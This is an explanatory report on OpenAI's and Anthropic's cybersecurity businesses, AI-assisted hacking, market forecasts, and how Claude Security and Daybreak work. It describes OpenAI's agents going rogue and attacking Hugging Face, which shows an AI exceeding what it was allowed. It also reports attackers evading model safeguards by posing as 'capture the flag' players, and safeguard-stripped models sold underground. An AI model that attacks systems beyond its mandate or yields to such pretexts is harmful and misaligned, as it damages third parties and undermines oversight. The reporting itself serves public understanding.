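# OpenAI and Anthropic in the cybersecurity market as AI hacking grows

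## How computer break-ins work and what AI changes

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude, spent 2026 building businesses in cybersecurity, the protection of computers and data from intruders. Over the same period, criminals and government hackers began using AI tools to break in. *Hackers are running riot with AI. Its makers want to cash in* (Hindustan Times, 2 November 2026) reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, expects cybersecurity to become a "huge business" for the company within two years. Anthropic named the field as a near-term opportunity in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October, according to *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the same filing, Anthropic cautioned that people can also use a model's ability to find weaknesses for attacks.

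Four days later, *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) described state-backed hackers working at unusual speed. One group with links to China had used an AI-powered tool called Artex against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries over 11 days. But the size of an attack is a poor guide to whether AI was involved. The most visible attack of that week, in which hackers tampered with the refrigeration of dozens of European grocery stores in one night, may not have used AI. Sabin wrote that no clear evidence yet linked AI to it. EconoTimes pointed out that public disclosures also did not connect AI to the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October.

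### The course of a break-in

An imaginary food wholesaler has a few hundred staff. Shops order through its website, employees log in from home, and a handful of servers hold the accounts and customer records. A criminal group starts by looking at what the wholesaler exposes to the internet and notices that the ordering website runs an old version of a common software component. That version has a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what they should not be able to do.

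The component's maker already knows about the flaw and has issued a patch, a change to the software that removes it. But a patch protects only those who install it, and the wholesaler has not. If no patch existed, the group would have a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no patch when someone finds or first uses it. Most successful attacks in Britain still rely on known flaws, stolen passwords and deceit rather than zero-days, according to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the country's cyber defence agency. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports agency figures showing that about 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with an attack on a public-facing application, an attack on a remote service, misuse of a valid account, or phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or running harmful files. Phishing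 and account misuse may need no software flaw.

The group gets into the wholesaler's web server with an exploit, a program or method that makes use of a vulnerability. The server holds little of value, so the intruders look around and find a password that an employee left in a settings file. They use it to reach a second machine, then an administrator's account, and finally the accounts server and the backups. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, build simulated networks that follow the same pattern, with a chain of steps starting at the first point of access. At the end of its own chain, the group carries out a ransomware attack: it copies the customer records, scrambles the wholesaler's files and demands money to restore them.

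The wholesaler's security staff have work to do at each stage. Before anyone attacks, they need to find the weaknesses in their own systems and triage them, which means checking which reported flaws are real and which are urgent. Some reports will be false positives, where the reported flaw doesn't exist. Staff then need to patch the real flaws, which can mean taking the ordering website offline on a working day. Once an intruder is inside, they need to detect the break-in. For example, a login to the accounts server from the web server at three in the morning should raise an alarm. They then respond by isolating the affected machines, changing passwords and restoring files from backups that the intruder could not reach.

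A firm can also hire people to try to break into its systems and find weaknesses, which is called penetration testing. The testers follow much the same steps as the criminal group, but they have permission and report what they find instead of stealing anything.

### What AI makes cheaper or faster

Attackers have used chatbots to draft phishing emails and ransom notes and to sort large amounts of stolen data for anything valuable, according to *AI is on its way to upending cybersecurity*, an April 2026 New York Times article published in The Star. AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, bring a larger change. An agent can run a scan, read the result, choose what to try next and carry on after a failure. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think-tank, wrote that current models can find vulnerabilities at scale, judge which ones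 are exploitable, write the exploit and, increasingly, attempt the break-in with little human guidance.

For the wholesaler, AI changes the search stage most. A human gang has limited time and must choose its targets, so an unremarkable company with a neglected website might go years without being targeted. Agents can try thousands of such companies. The NCSC's staff wrote in November that a forgotten key or an unprotected connection point between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years, "can be found in minutes" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). They said agents are fast and cheap, search exhaustively and learn quickly from failure.

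Defenders also have less time to patch. Attackers can use a published patch to work out roughly where the flaw was, then attack anyone who has not installed it. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had already fallen to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Speed also matters after a break-in. Some hackers specialise in breaking in and selling the access to others. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud told the New York Times that these handovers once took as much as eight hours and now take about 20 seconds, sometimes with the help of AI agents. DeSouza runs Google Cloud's security products business and so has something to sell. His claim that handovers have become faster is easier to accept than his exact figures, and ordinary automation may account for part of the change.

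The NCSC said in the same November post that none of the weaknesses it saw agents exploit were new, and that good basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen. The agency judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI was unlikely to change what hostile groups want and highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency with which they pursue it. Today's agents try so many things that a company watching its network can spot them easily, but the NCSC warned that future tools might be built for stealth.

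Criminals were slow to adopt AI, partly because access was restricted, costs were high and their existing methods worked well enough. Researchers said in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) that these barriers were starting to fall by July 2026. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside their maker's control, were approaching the hacking skill of the leading companies' models, and underground markets had begun selling models with their safeguards defeated.

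In November it was still unclear how far this had raised the number of attacks. Early in the month, officials saw software makers fixing flaws at record rates but no matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Both statements can be true, because a gang that switches to an AI tool adds to the count of AI-assisted attacks even if it attacks no more often.

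### Why the skill is dual use

An agent that finds and reports a flaw in the wholesaler's website does the same work whether the report goes to the staff, who will patch the flaw, or to the gang, who will exploit it. People in the field call a capability that serves both defence and attack "dual use". OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledged that capabilities that help defenders find vulnerabilities also help malicious actors scale their attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, called many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

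Artex shows that a tool needs little change to go from security testing to attacks. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike tried it and told Sabin that it did what a penetration tester would do, at a scale and speed he thought no human could match. The NCSC likewise said that the frameworks now appearing in attacks were first designed for authorised testing.

Dual use makes restrictions hard to design, because a request to test a system looks much the same whether it comes from the system's owner or an attacker. Attackers have got past models' safeguards by claiming to be playing "capture the flag", a training game in which engineers practise finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Some experts quoted by The Star concluded that a model that refuses security-testing requests may turn away an honest defender while a persistent attacker finds a way round. AI companies have responded with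 trusted access schemes, which give vetted users models with fewer restrictions on security work.

### Many holes against one

The defender's basic difficulty is that the gang needs only one way in. Suppose the wholesaler has 100 systems facing the internet, and at any moment each has a 99% chance of being free of exploitable flaws. If the flaws occur independently, the chance that all 100 systems are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves about a 63% chance of at least one way in, even though the staff do their job well. AI doesn't change that figure, but it makes it more likely that somebody finds the opening before the staff close it.

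Once the gang is inside, each further step gives the defender another chance to detect it. If the intruders need five more steps and each carries a 20% chance of setting off an alarm, they finish unnoticed only about a third of the time. But an alarm helps only if somebody acts on it in time, and Google researchers have described a China-linked group that gained deep access to a victim's network in as little as 15 minutes.

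Defenders hold other advantages. A software maker can read its own source code, the human-readable text of a program, while outsiders often have only the finished product. This advantage disappears with open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Makers and large users can also get the strongest AI models first. The Economist's *Examining the Mythos* describes how Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early use of its Claude Mythos Preview model so that they could repair widely used software before similar models spread. Only defenders can patch a flaw, which removes it for every attacker wherever people install the fix. The NCSC argued in its annual review that the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders, who own the systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as normal behaviour.

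Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who sits on OpenAI's board, argues that defenders have the easier job because they only have to find a hole, while an attacker must find it and then make meaningful use of it. That is fair about finding holes, but it leaves out fixing them, which is where Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, sees the trouble. Attackers get a clear signal of success, which suits automated tools, because an exploit either works or fails. A defensive action often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch or firewall rule can stop the business just as an attack can. Chismon argued that someone therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

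Chismon's argument and the annual review are compatible if the first describes the present and the second is a conditional forecast; the agency itself said the advantage "is not a given". Researchers who spoke to The Economist also expected defenders to gain in the long run. The period before then is the hard part, because AI helps both sides find vulnerabilities faster, but installing fixes still depends on maintenance windows and cautious managers. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used across the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October alone, and organisations running it then had to work out which of those patches they needed.

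### Who takes part

The AI labs, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make the models and increasingly sell security products built on them. Established security firms such as CrowdStrike and SentinelOne protect customers' systems and publish reports on the attackers they have observed, known as threat intelligence. These firms can be both customers and competitors of the labs. OpenAI supplies its cyber models to approved security providers, which build them into their own tools and services. Start-ups take narrower roles. Irregular, for example, measures how well AI models attack real devices, databases and networks that keep their normal defences, as it explains in *FrontierCyber*.

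Much of the repair work falls on the maintainers of free software, many of them volunteers, whose programs almost everyone else's products use. From 2025, people using AI sent them large numbers of reports of flaws. Many early reports were wrong, but by spring 2026 the tools were finding real bugs at a remarkable rate. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used Curl project, said that using them well could make a person much better at finding problems. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic offers participating projects a free scanner that sends its findings without human review, which leaves maintainers to triage them. The labs have made flaws easier to find, but some of the resulting work falls to people who have no cybersecurity revenue.

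### Chronology, late 2025 to December 2026

- Late 2025: Anthropic says Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its AI in an attempt to infiltrate roughly 30 companies and government agencies, as The Star recounted.
- February 2026: Anthropic presents Claude Opus 4.6 as a model that excels at finding security flaws, the subject of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities*.
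- March 2026: An Anthropic researcher reveals a serious Linux flaw, found with AI, that had apparently gone undiscovered since 2003, according to The Star.
- April 2026: AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.
- April 2026: OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted model for vetted defenders, discussed in the blog post *The Zero-Day Intern Never Sleeps* (2026).
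- June 2026: The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warns that AI will transform cyber attack and defence within months.
- July 2026: OpenAI's own agents go rogue and target the AI company Hugging Face, an incident recalled in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026).
- 27 August 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations call for urgent work on cyber defence in an open letter, covered by Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*.
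- October 2026: Hackers compromise the European Commission, reportedly with Artex, according to Martin.
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic names cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity in its filing with the US regulator.
- 3 November 2026: The NCSC predicts that attackers will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028.
- 24 November 2026: The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September.
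- 1 December 2026: AISI announces, in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled have beaten its hardest simulated network.
- 1 December 2026: The NCSC tells organisations to reassess their risks in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

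## What OpenAI and Anthropic say they will earn from cybersecurity

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to earn a lot of money from cybersecurity, but in public they have mostly described their hopes for the business and said very little about its sales. Anthropic gave its view in a prospectus, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. OpenAI's view comes mainly from remarks by Sarah Friar, its finance chief, and Greg Brockman, its president. Investors can sue over errors in a prospectus far more easily than over an optimistic remark to a journalist, so Anthropic's wording deserves somewhat more trust, though neither kind of source shows that customers are buying.

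### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a Form S-1 registration statement and intended to list its shares on Nasdaq. It had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price, and the registration had not taken effect.

The filing names cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity and describes a product, Claude Security, that examines a customer's code, triages possible flaws and helps write repairs. EconoTimes's report on this part of the filing gave no revenue, customer numbers or sales forecast for the product.

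Security would have to earn billions of dollars a year to make up a significant share of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Four quarters at that pace would come to about $67 billion. A tenth of that would be about $6.7 billion, or 67 contracts worth $100 million a year each. Security sales of $670 million a year would be a good result for most software companies but only about 1% of Anthropic's revenue.

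The October filing does not include the third-quarter figure. Some critics took this as a sign that Anthropic was hiding a weak quarter, since revenue had grown 45% in three months, which was slow for the company. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely, because Anthropic had only 26 days after the quarter ended to prepare full statements to SEC standards. He expected the next amendment to include the results and the share price.

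Mowshowitz's reading of the filing also suggests that security is a modest part of the pitch to investors. None of his ten main takeaways is about security, and he says the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning using AI to build better AI. Security may still become a large source of income.

Anthropic has a strong legal reason to describe Claude Security accurately in its filing. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement says something false about an important matter or leaves out something important that it should have included. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. This liability applies to the text in force when the registration takes effect, so Anthropic could still correct the October version. Liability is a much weaker check on the word "opportunity", because a market can be a real opportunity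 and still bring in less than the company hoped.

US law also helps to explain why a prospectus might contain no sales forecast for a new product. Listed companies get some legal protection when their forecasts turn out wrong, but this protection does not cover initial public offerings. A company planning to go public therefore has good reason to leave out its projections, even if its managers are confident in them. If Anthropic's prospectus had no forecast, readers could infer little from that about how much the company expects to sell.

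Anthropic warns in the filing that attackers can also use its models' ability to find weaknesses. This is more credible than a sales claim because it is unwelcome news for prospective shareholders. But companies routinely put risk warnings in prospectuses, partly because shareholders who were told of a risk will find it harder to sue if it comes true. The warning confirms that Anthropic regards the skill as dual use, but it does not indicate how often attackers use Claude or how much harm Anthropic expects.

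In September, before the filing, *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber and colleagues, 2026) said that everyone saw the irony of the two companies profiting from defence tools.

### OpenAI's forecasts

The Economist first published Friar's forecast of a "huge business" within two years, and the Hindustan Times later carried it. As reported, the forecast gave no dollar amount and didn't define "huge", so people could reasonably disagree about whether, for example, $3 billion in OpenAI security sales in 2028 would fulfil it.

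Within weeks, Brockman and Friar made a bolder claim, telling an interviewer that cybersecurity would be a bigger opportunity for OpenAI than coding, according to *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026), a short item from the Chinese financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇). The headline says only that the security business *may* become larger than the coding business, while the text says the two executives think it *will* be the bigger opportunity.

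"Opportunity" is also a vaguer word than "business". It can mean the sales OpenAI expects to make, or the total customers might one day spend, of which OpenAI would win some part. The claim is fairly easy to defend in the second sense, since every organisation with computers needs to protect them and far fewer write much software. If Brockman and Friar meant sales, their forecast was ambitious, and the Gelonghui item gives no date for it.

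Coding sets a high bar because it has been one of the AI industry's great commercial successes. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) put Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $47 billion in late May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The consultancy attributed the rise mainly to business adoption and to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Later results are consistent with the May figure. If third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was 45% above the previous quarter, second-quarter revenue was about $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year.

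Sales rose fivefold in about five months, so a new line of AI products being small today is not enough reason to dismiss a two-year forecast for it. But a security business would have to catch up with a coding business that may still be growing quickly.

Outside observers were unsure how OpenAI planned to reach that goal. In November, The Information published an article titled *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*.

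An executive who promotes a business in an interview takes less legal risk than a company that does so in a prospectus. General rules against securities fraud still apply, but an investor would normally have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and US courts tend to treat vague optimism, such as "huge business", as sales talk. Friar's and Brockman's comments are still good evidence of where senior managers want to direct money and staff.

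They also had reason to be optimistic in public, because a company preparing to list its shares benefits if investors believe it has a large new source of income. *'Another Fundraise'* (Pearl, 2026) cites CNBC reporting that OpenAI had confidentially filed its own prospectus by June. Friar told staff in August that a share sale was "a milestone, another fundraise" and that the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March gave it flexibility. While the filing remained confidential, investors could not check Friar's forecast against OpenAI's accounts.

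Forecasts in this industry have also been too cautious. When Anthropic first filed confidentially, Futurum Group reported that the company projected positive cash flow by 2027 or 2028. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and the second covers only half a year. Still, revenue has changed so fast that the companies' own projections have been both too high and too low.

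### Why Brockman expects defenders to buy more

Brockman bases his case for the business on the threat of AI hacking. After OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he said the incident showed how good the models were at security work and that defenders should have access to the same abilities. He hoped defenders could spend "10 times as much compute" on securing software as anyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026).

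Compute is the processing power that a model uses, and OpenAI charges customers for using its models, so a tenfold increase in defenders' compute would mean far more revenue for whoever supplies it. Searching more code with more agents probably does find more flaws, which supports Brockman's argument, but his recommendation on public safety is also a sales target. Some observers wondered whether OpenAI had staged the incident to advertise its models. Fortune reported that there was no evidence of this and that OpenAI's safety teams had been alarmed.

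In August, Brockman wrote that open-weight models were only months behind the leading models in cyber skill, and that another one due at the end of the month would probably make the threat grow faster, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. If he is right, a company that expects criminals to have such tools by Christmas will want to find and fix its security flaws before then, and may pay well for the best model available.

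The same fact could hurt OpenAI's sales, because defenders can run open-weight models too and pay only for the computing. If a free model finds most of what the leading model finds, OpenAI can charge a high price only for the rest, or for the service built around the model. Brockman's argument is a stronger case for heavy spending on AI defence than for OpenAI's share of that spending.

### A sales chief from a security company

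In August, OpenAI replaced its chief revenue officer, the executive in charge of sales, with someone from the security industry.

Denise Dresser joined OpenAI in December 2025 after running Slack, the workplace messaging company. She told staff that she was leaving to "pursue other opportunities", in a note that The Verge reported and WorldPing's *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI* summarised. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* later reported that Brockman had phoned her in August and told her that her time at the company was coming to an end. Both accounts can be accurate, since departure notes rarely mention who made the decision.

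Dali Rajic, who had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cloud security company, took over. Brad Lightcap, who had spent eight years at OpenAI and had already given up the role of chief operating officer, left two days before Dresser. The Next Web linked the departures to Brockman's public warnings about cyber skill and called the result a consolidation.

Appointing a sales chief is a bigger commitment than giving an interview, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI intends. Large organisations often buy security through a chief information security officer, who has a separate budget and many existing suppliers. Rajic, who helped run Wiz, would know those buyers. But a chief revenue officer sells everything the company makes. The Next Web described Dresser's job as leading the push for business customers against Anthropic, and OpenAI could have chosen Rajic for general skill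 in selling to large companies. The Information's headline links Brockman's push into security to a dispute over safety, which makes it more plausible that OpenAI chose Rajic to sell security but does not prove it.

Brockman also courted customers directly. Axios' *OpenAI convening security leaders ahead of cyber announcement* (2026) reports that OpenAI invited roughly 300 corporate security leaders, some from the 100 largest American companies, to a summit at its headquarters on 3 September. Before the event, a spokesperson said Brockman would announce wider access to OpenAI's tools for public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The guest list shows whom OpenAI hoped to sell to, but not how many of them signed contracts.

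On its *Daybreak* product page, OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits for its security programme. Credits let customers use the models without paying, so some of this use will bring in no money at first. It may lead to sales later if security teams build their routines around the tools and start paying when the credits run out. For now, a rise in the number of organisations using Daybreak would be weak evidence of revenue.

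OpenAI is also restricting access to its strongest product. It released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small number of approved customers because of concern about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). A company can earn a great deal from a few large customers, but such restrictions limit how quickly sales can grow.

### What it would take to match coding

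If the world spends M dollars a year on security and a lab earns C dollars a year from coding, the claim that security could outgrow coding implies that the lab could capture more than C/M of all security spending.

These inputs are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of either company's sales. Suppose the world spends $250 billion a year on security and a lab earns $20 billion a year from coding. Suppose also that the lab could in principle win any part of the security market, that neither figure changes, and that no sale counts as both coding and security. To earn as much from security as from coding, the lab would need 20/250, or 8%, of the world's security spending.

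| Case | Coding revenue a year | Security spending open to the lab | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $20 billion | $250 billion | 8% |
| Only a quarter of the market is open to AI labs | $20 billion | $62.5 billion | 32% |
| Two years pass; coding grows 50% a year, security spending 10% | $45 billion | $302.5 billion | 15% |
| Coding is half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace | $33.6 billion | $250 billion | 13% |

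The result depends most on how much of the market an AI lab can reach. Security budgets pay for firewalls, login systems, protection against fraudulent email, outside consultants and finding flaws in code. An AI model might take over some of this work but will not replace all of it soon. If only a quarter of the spending is within reach, the lab would need to win nearly a third of that quarter while competing with rivals for the same customers.

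Coding sales are growing too. At the growth rates in the table, a lab that won 8% of the security market over two years would have security sales only a little over half as large as its coding sales. For Friar and Brockman's claim to hold, security sales would have to grow faster than coding sales for long enough to close the gap, or coding growth would have to slow.

The last row uses Anthropic's revenue, although Brockman and Friar were talking about OpenAI. It assumes that half of that revenue comes from coding, which is only a guess. Even if all of Anthropic's $67 billion a year came from coding, matching that amount in cybersecurity would take 27% of a $250 billion market.

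Two of the assumptions bias the result in the other direction. The calculation assumes that total security spending is fixed, so the labs can earn money only by taking it from existing suppliers. If companies spend more because they fear AI attacks, the labs could grow without displacing those suppliers.

It also assumes that coding and security are separate businesses, but they overlap. OpenAI's security products run on Codex, its coding agent, and Claude Security reads customers' code and helps repair it. Suppose the food wholesaler from the previous section pays $50,000 for an agent to find a flaw in its ordering website and rewrite the faulty code. An accountant could record the sale under coding or security. A lab could make security revenue overtake coding revenue just by reclassifying enough of these sales. Any company that claims security has overtaken coding should explain how it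 classified its sales.

Another accounting problem arises when OpenAI sells through security firms that build its cyber models into their own services. If a customer pays such a firm $100 and the firm passes $40 to the lab, the lab might report $100 of revenue and a $60 cost for the firm's share, or only $40 of revenue. Accountants call these gross and net reporting, and under the rules the choice depends on who controls the service before the customer gets it. Futurum Group warned that Anthropic's use of gross reporting inflated its headline revenue compared with companies that report net. The same difference could distort any comparison between the two labs' security sales.

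### A $50 billion forecast

The companies have not given a figure, but the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the leading AI labs together to earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *AI Labs Could Earn $50 Billion From Cyber Defense in 2027*). That is about three-quarters of Anthropic's total annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. If the security market is worth $250 billion, as assumed, the labs would take a fifth of all spending within about a year.

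SemiAnalysis relied partly on the labs' investor relations teams, who told the firm that several corporate defence deals were already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each. Of all these statements, this is the closest to evidence of sales, and it is more specific than anything Friar or Brockman is reported to have said. However, it comes from people whose job is to interest investors, and a news site reported it secondhand from SemiAnalysis.

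Taken at face value, the deals also fall far short of the $50 billion forecast. Ten contracts worth $100 million each would bring in $1 billion, or 2% of the forecast, and less per year if they run for several years. To reach $50 billion in 2027, the labs would need the equivalent of 500 such contracts, or 5,000 worth $10 million each, paid in full that year. The forecast may prove right if large banks, utilities and governments all decide within a few months that they need the tools, but it depends on many purchases that the labs have not yet announced.

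## The security products and how they work

OpenAI and Anthropic's potential earnings from security depend on products that were still new in late 2026. Anthropic's Claude Security was in public beta, and OpenAI had introduced two of its Daybreak products only in November. Both companies mainly sell tools that search a customer's code for vulnerabilities and draft patches. OpenAI also gives approved customers direct use of its cyber models and supplies the models to security firms, which build them into their own services.

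### Three ways to find a flaw

Suppose the food wholesaler's ordering website lets each shop look up its invoices. A shop owner opens one, sees that the web address ends in 1041, changes the number to 1042, and gets another shop's invoice. The page checks that visitors have logged in, but not that the invoice is theirs. Security staff call this flaw broken access control.

Older scanners compare code with a list of known dangerous patterns. A typical rule flags code that pastes a visitor's text straight into a database command, which could let the visitor insert their own command (an attack called SQL injection). These scanners are quick and give the same result every time. But the invoice page contains no dangerous pattern. It retrieves an invoice from the database in the normal way, and a general rule cannot determine whose invoice it should be.

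Fuzzing means running a program repeatedly with random or slightly altered input to see whether it misbehaves, usually by crashing. It is good at finding memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data. A crash is clear evidence of a fault, and VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory flaws in an early search of open-source software because those were the easiest to confirm. Fuzzing can miss flaws that don't cause a crash. A fuzzer that tried thousands of invoice numbers on the wholesaler's site would just receive thousands of ordinary invoices.

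Random input also rarely passes precise checks. For example, a program might reject every file that doesn't begin with a particular four-byte code. There are 2^32 possible codes, or about 4.3 billion, so random guessing at 1,000 files a second would take about 50 days on average to find the right one. Modern fuzzers do far better because they start from valid files and keep the changes that reach new parts of the program. But anyone who can read the program can find the code without guessing.

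A language model also reads the program. Without needing a rule about invoices, it can notice that the pages for orders and delivery addresses both check which shop is making the request, while the invoice page doesn't, and infer that the programmer meant to include the check. Anthropic says on its *Claude Security* product page that Claude can follow data across files and read a project's Git history, the record of past changes to the code. That history can help if someone once fixed the same mistake on the orders page but overlooked the invoice page.

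| Method | What it looks for | Would it find the invoice flaw? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching | Code that resembles a known mistake | Probably not, unless someone writes a rule for this website | Misses unfamiliar flaws and flags safe code that looks dangerous |
| Fuzzing | Input that makes the program crash or misbehave | Probably not, because the page appears to work | Has little to go on when a wrong answer looks normal |
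| Reasoning about purpose | Code that doesn't do what its authors seem to have intended | Quite possibly | Can misjudge what the authors intended |

The methods also work well together. In February, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 fuzzers and debuggers, which are tools for examining a program as it runs, and it found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic used this research to promote its product on an earlier *Claude Security* page. The research is good evidence that Claude can find memory errors, but weaker evidence for Claude Security's main selling point, that it catches mistakes in a program's logic, like the one on the invoice page.

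### Claude Security, from scan to repair

To use Claude Security, the wholesaler would need Anthropic's Enterprise plan and Claude Code access for each user, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Use Claude Security*. The wholesaler would then connect up to eight repositories, which store code and its past versions.

Claude first reads the code and writes a threat model, which describes how the software runs, who can reach it and which risks the company accepts. The wholesaler's staff can correct this description and add their own documents. Without their help, Claude may overrate a flaw in an administration page, for example, if the code doesn't show that only computers inside the office can reach the page.

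The first full scan takes several minutes to several hours. If Claude spots the missing check on the invoice page, it tries to disprove the finding before reporting it. Anthropic says this step filters out false positives, which is plausible because checking one specific claim is often easier than searching a whole program. But if Claude misinterpreted how the website works during the scan, it may repeat the mistake when it reviews the finding.

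Claude then rates the flaw's severity. Anthropic reserves "critical" for flaws that let anyone on the network both read and change data without logging in. The invoice flaw requires a login and only reveals data. Claude would probably rate it "high" if the invoices contain bank details and "medium" if they show a few harmless fields.

The wholesaler's developers receive a report with the faulty lines of code, an explanation of how an attack would work and a suggested repair. Clicking "Fix" opens Claude Code, which drafts the patch. The original page looks up an invoice by its number alone, and the patch would also require the invoice to belong to the shop that is logged in.

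Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch because even a small one can cause problems. This one would lock out the wholesaler's accounts staff if they use the same page to look up every shop's invoices. A developer should log in as one shop to confirm that it can open its own invoices but not another shop's, then test the page with an accounts staff login.

When the developer adds the patch to the repository, Claude checks the code again and marks the finding as fixed, but the live website stays vulnerable until the wholesaler installs the new version. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* similarly cautions that the company's own repair figures include repairs that staff have recorded as complete but that have not necessarily been independently verified on a live system.

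After the first scan, Claude checks new changes to the code on no fixed schedule. Two scans of the same code can give different results because Claude doesn't follow the same path each time. If one scan had a 60% chance of finding the invoice flaw, and scans were independent, three scans would have a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³). But scans are not fully independent, so all three may miss a kind of mistake that the model tends to overlook. The customer also pays for each scan.

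Staff can dismiss a finding as a false positive, and Claude will keep it closed if a later scan reports it again. This saves them from reviewing the same false positive every week. But if they dismiss a real flaw by mistake, it could stay hidden until someone reopens the finding.

### Price, customers and limits

Anthropic charges for the tokens that Claude Security uses and adds no platform fee. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so the bill depends on how much code a customer has and how often that code changes. Customers can set a spending limit, but the documentation gives no typical cost for a scan, so the wholesaler would have to run one to find out.

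Many customers were not yet paying. Anthropic offered eligible organisations up to $25,000 in free use a month for two months, ending no later than 31 December 2026. Companies that already had the Enterprise plan on 21 October could use these credits until 21 December. As with OpenAI's credits, heavy use in November would therefore be weak evidence of future sales. Anthropic also moved most customers off an earlier version, which it retired on 23 November. Projects with scheduled scans normally switched to continuous monitoring automatically, so some customers could face unexpected charges when their credits run out.

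Anthropic chooses which customers it quotes. Its announcement *Claude Security is now in public beta* quotes Suha Can, chief security officer of the delivery company DoorDash, who said the product finds deep vulnerabilities accurately and sends them to engineers in the tools they already use. The statement shows that a large company uses the product but includes no figures.

Claude Security's scans use a Claude Mythos model, from Anthropic's most capable family for security work. Customers see the model's findings but cannot give it instructions directly. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this restriction lets defenders benefit from the model without making it available to people who might misuse it. Customers therefore don't need the vetting that Anthropic requires for less restricted use of its models.

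Customers may scan only code that their company owns and has the rights to scan. This excludes code they license from others, such as an outside open-source project. Anthropic also cannot offer Claude Security to organisations that require Anthropic to keep none of their data, and the product stops working for those that manage their own encryption keys. These limits may exclude some banks and public bodies with large security budgets.

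Such organisations can instead use the *Claude Security* plug-in, which runs inside Claude Code on their own machines. It uses whichever models the customer's account allows, but Anthropic keeps the Mythos-powered scans for the hosted product, so an organisation with strict data rules may get a weaker search. Anthropic's listing for the plug-in showed 8,580 installations, though many of those users may have tried it only once or never paid for a scan.

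### OpenAI's Daybreak products

OpenAI launched Daybreak in May 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported that organisations then had to request a scan or contact the sales team. By November, Daybreak had become the name for a range of products and access levels, some of them easy to confuse.

| Name | What the customer gets |
|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | General-purpose models that refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as reviewing and repairing code |
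| Daybreak Red | Specialised cyber models for authorised penetration testing and exploit development, with extra checks on users |
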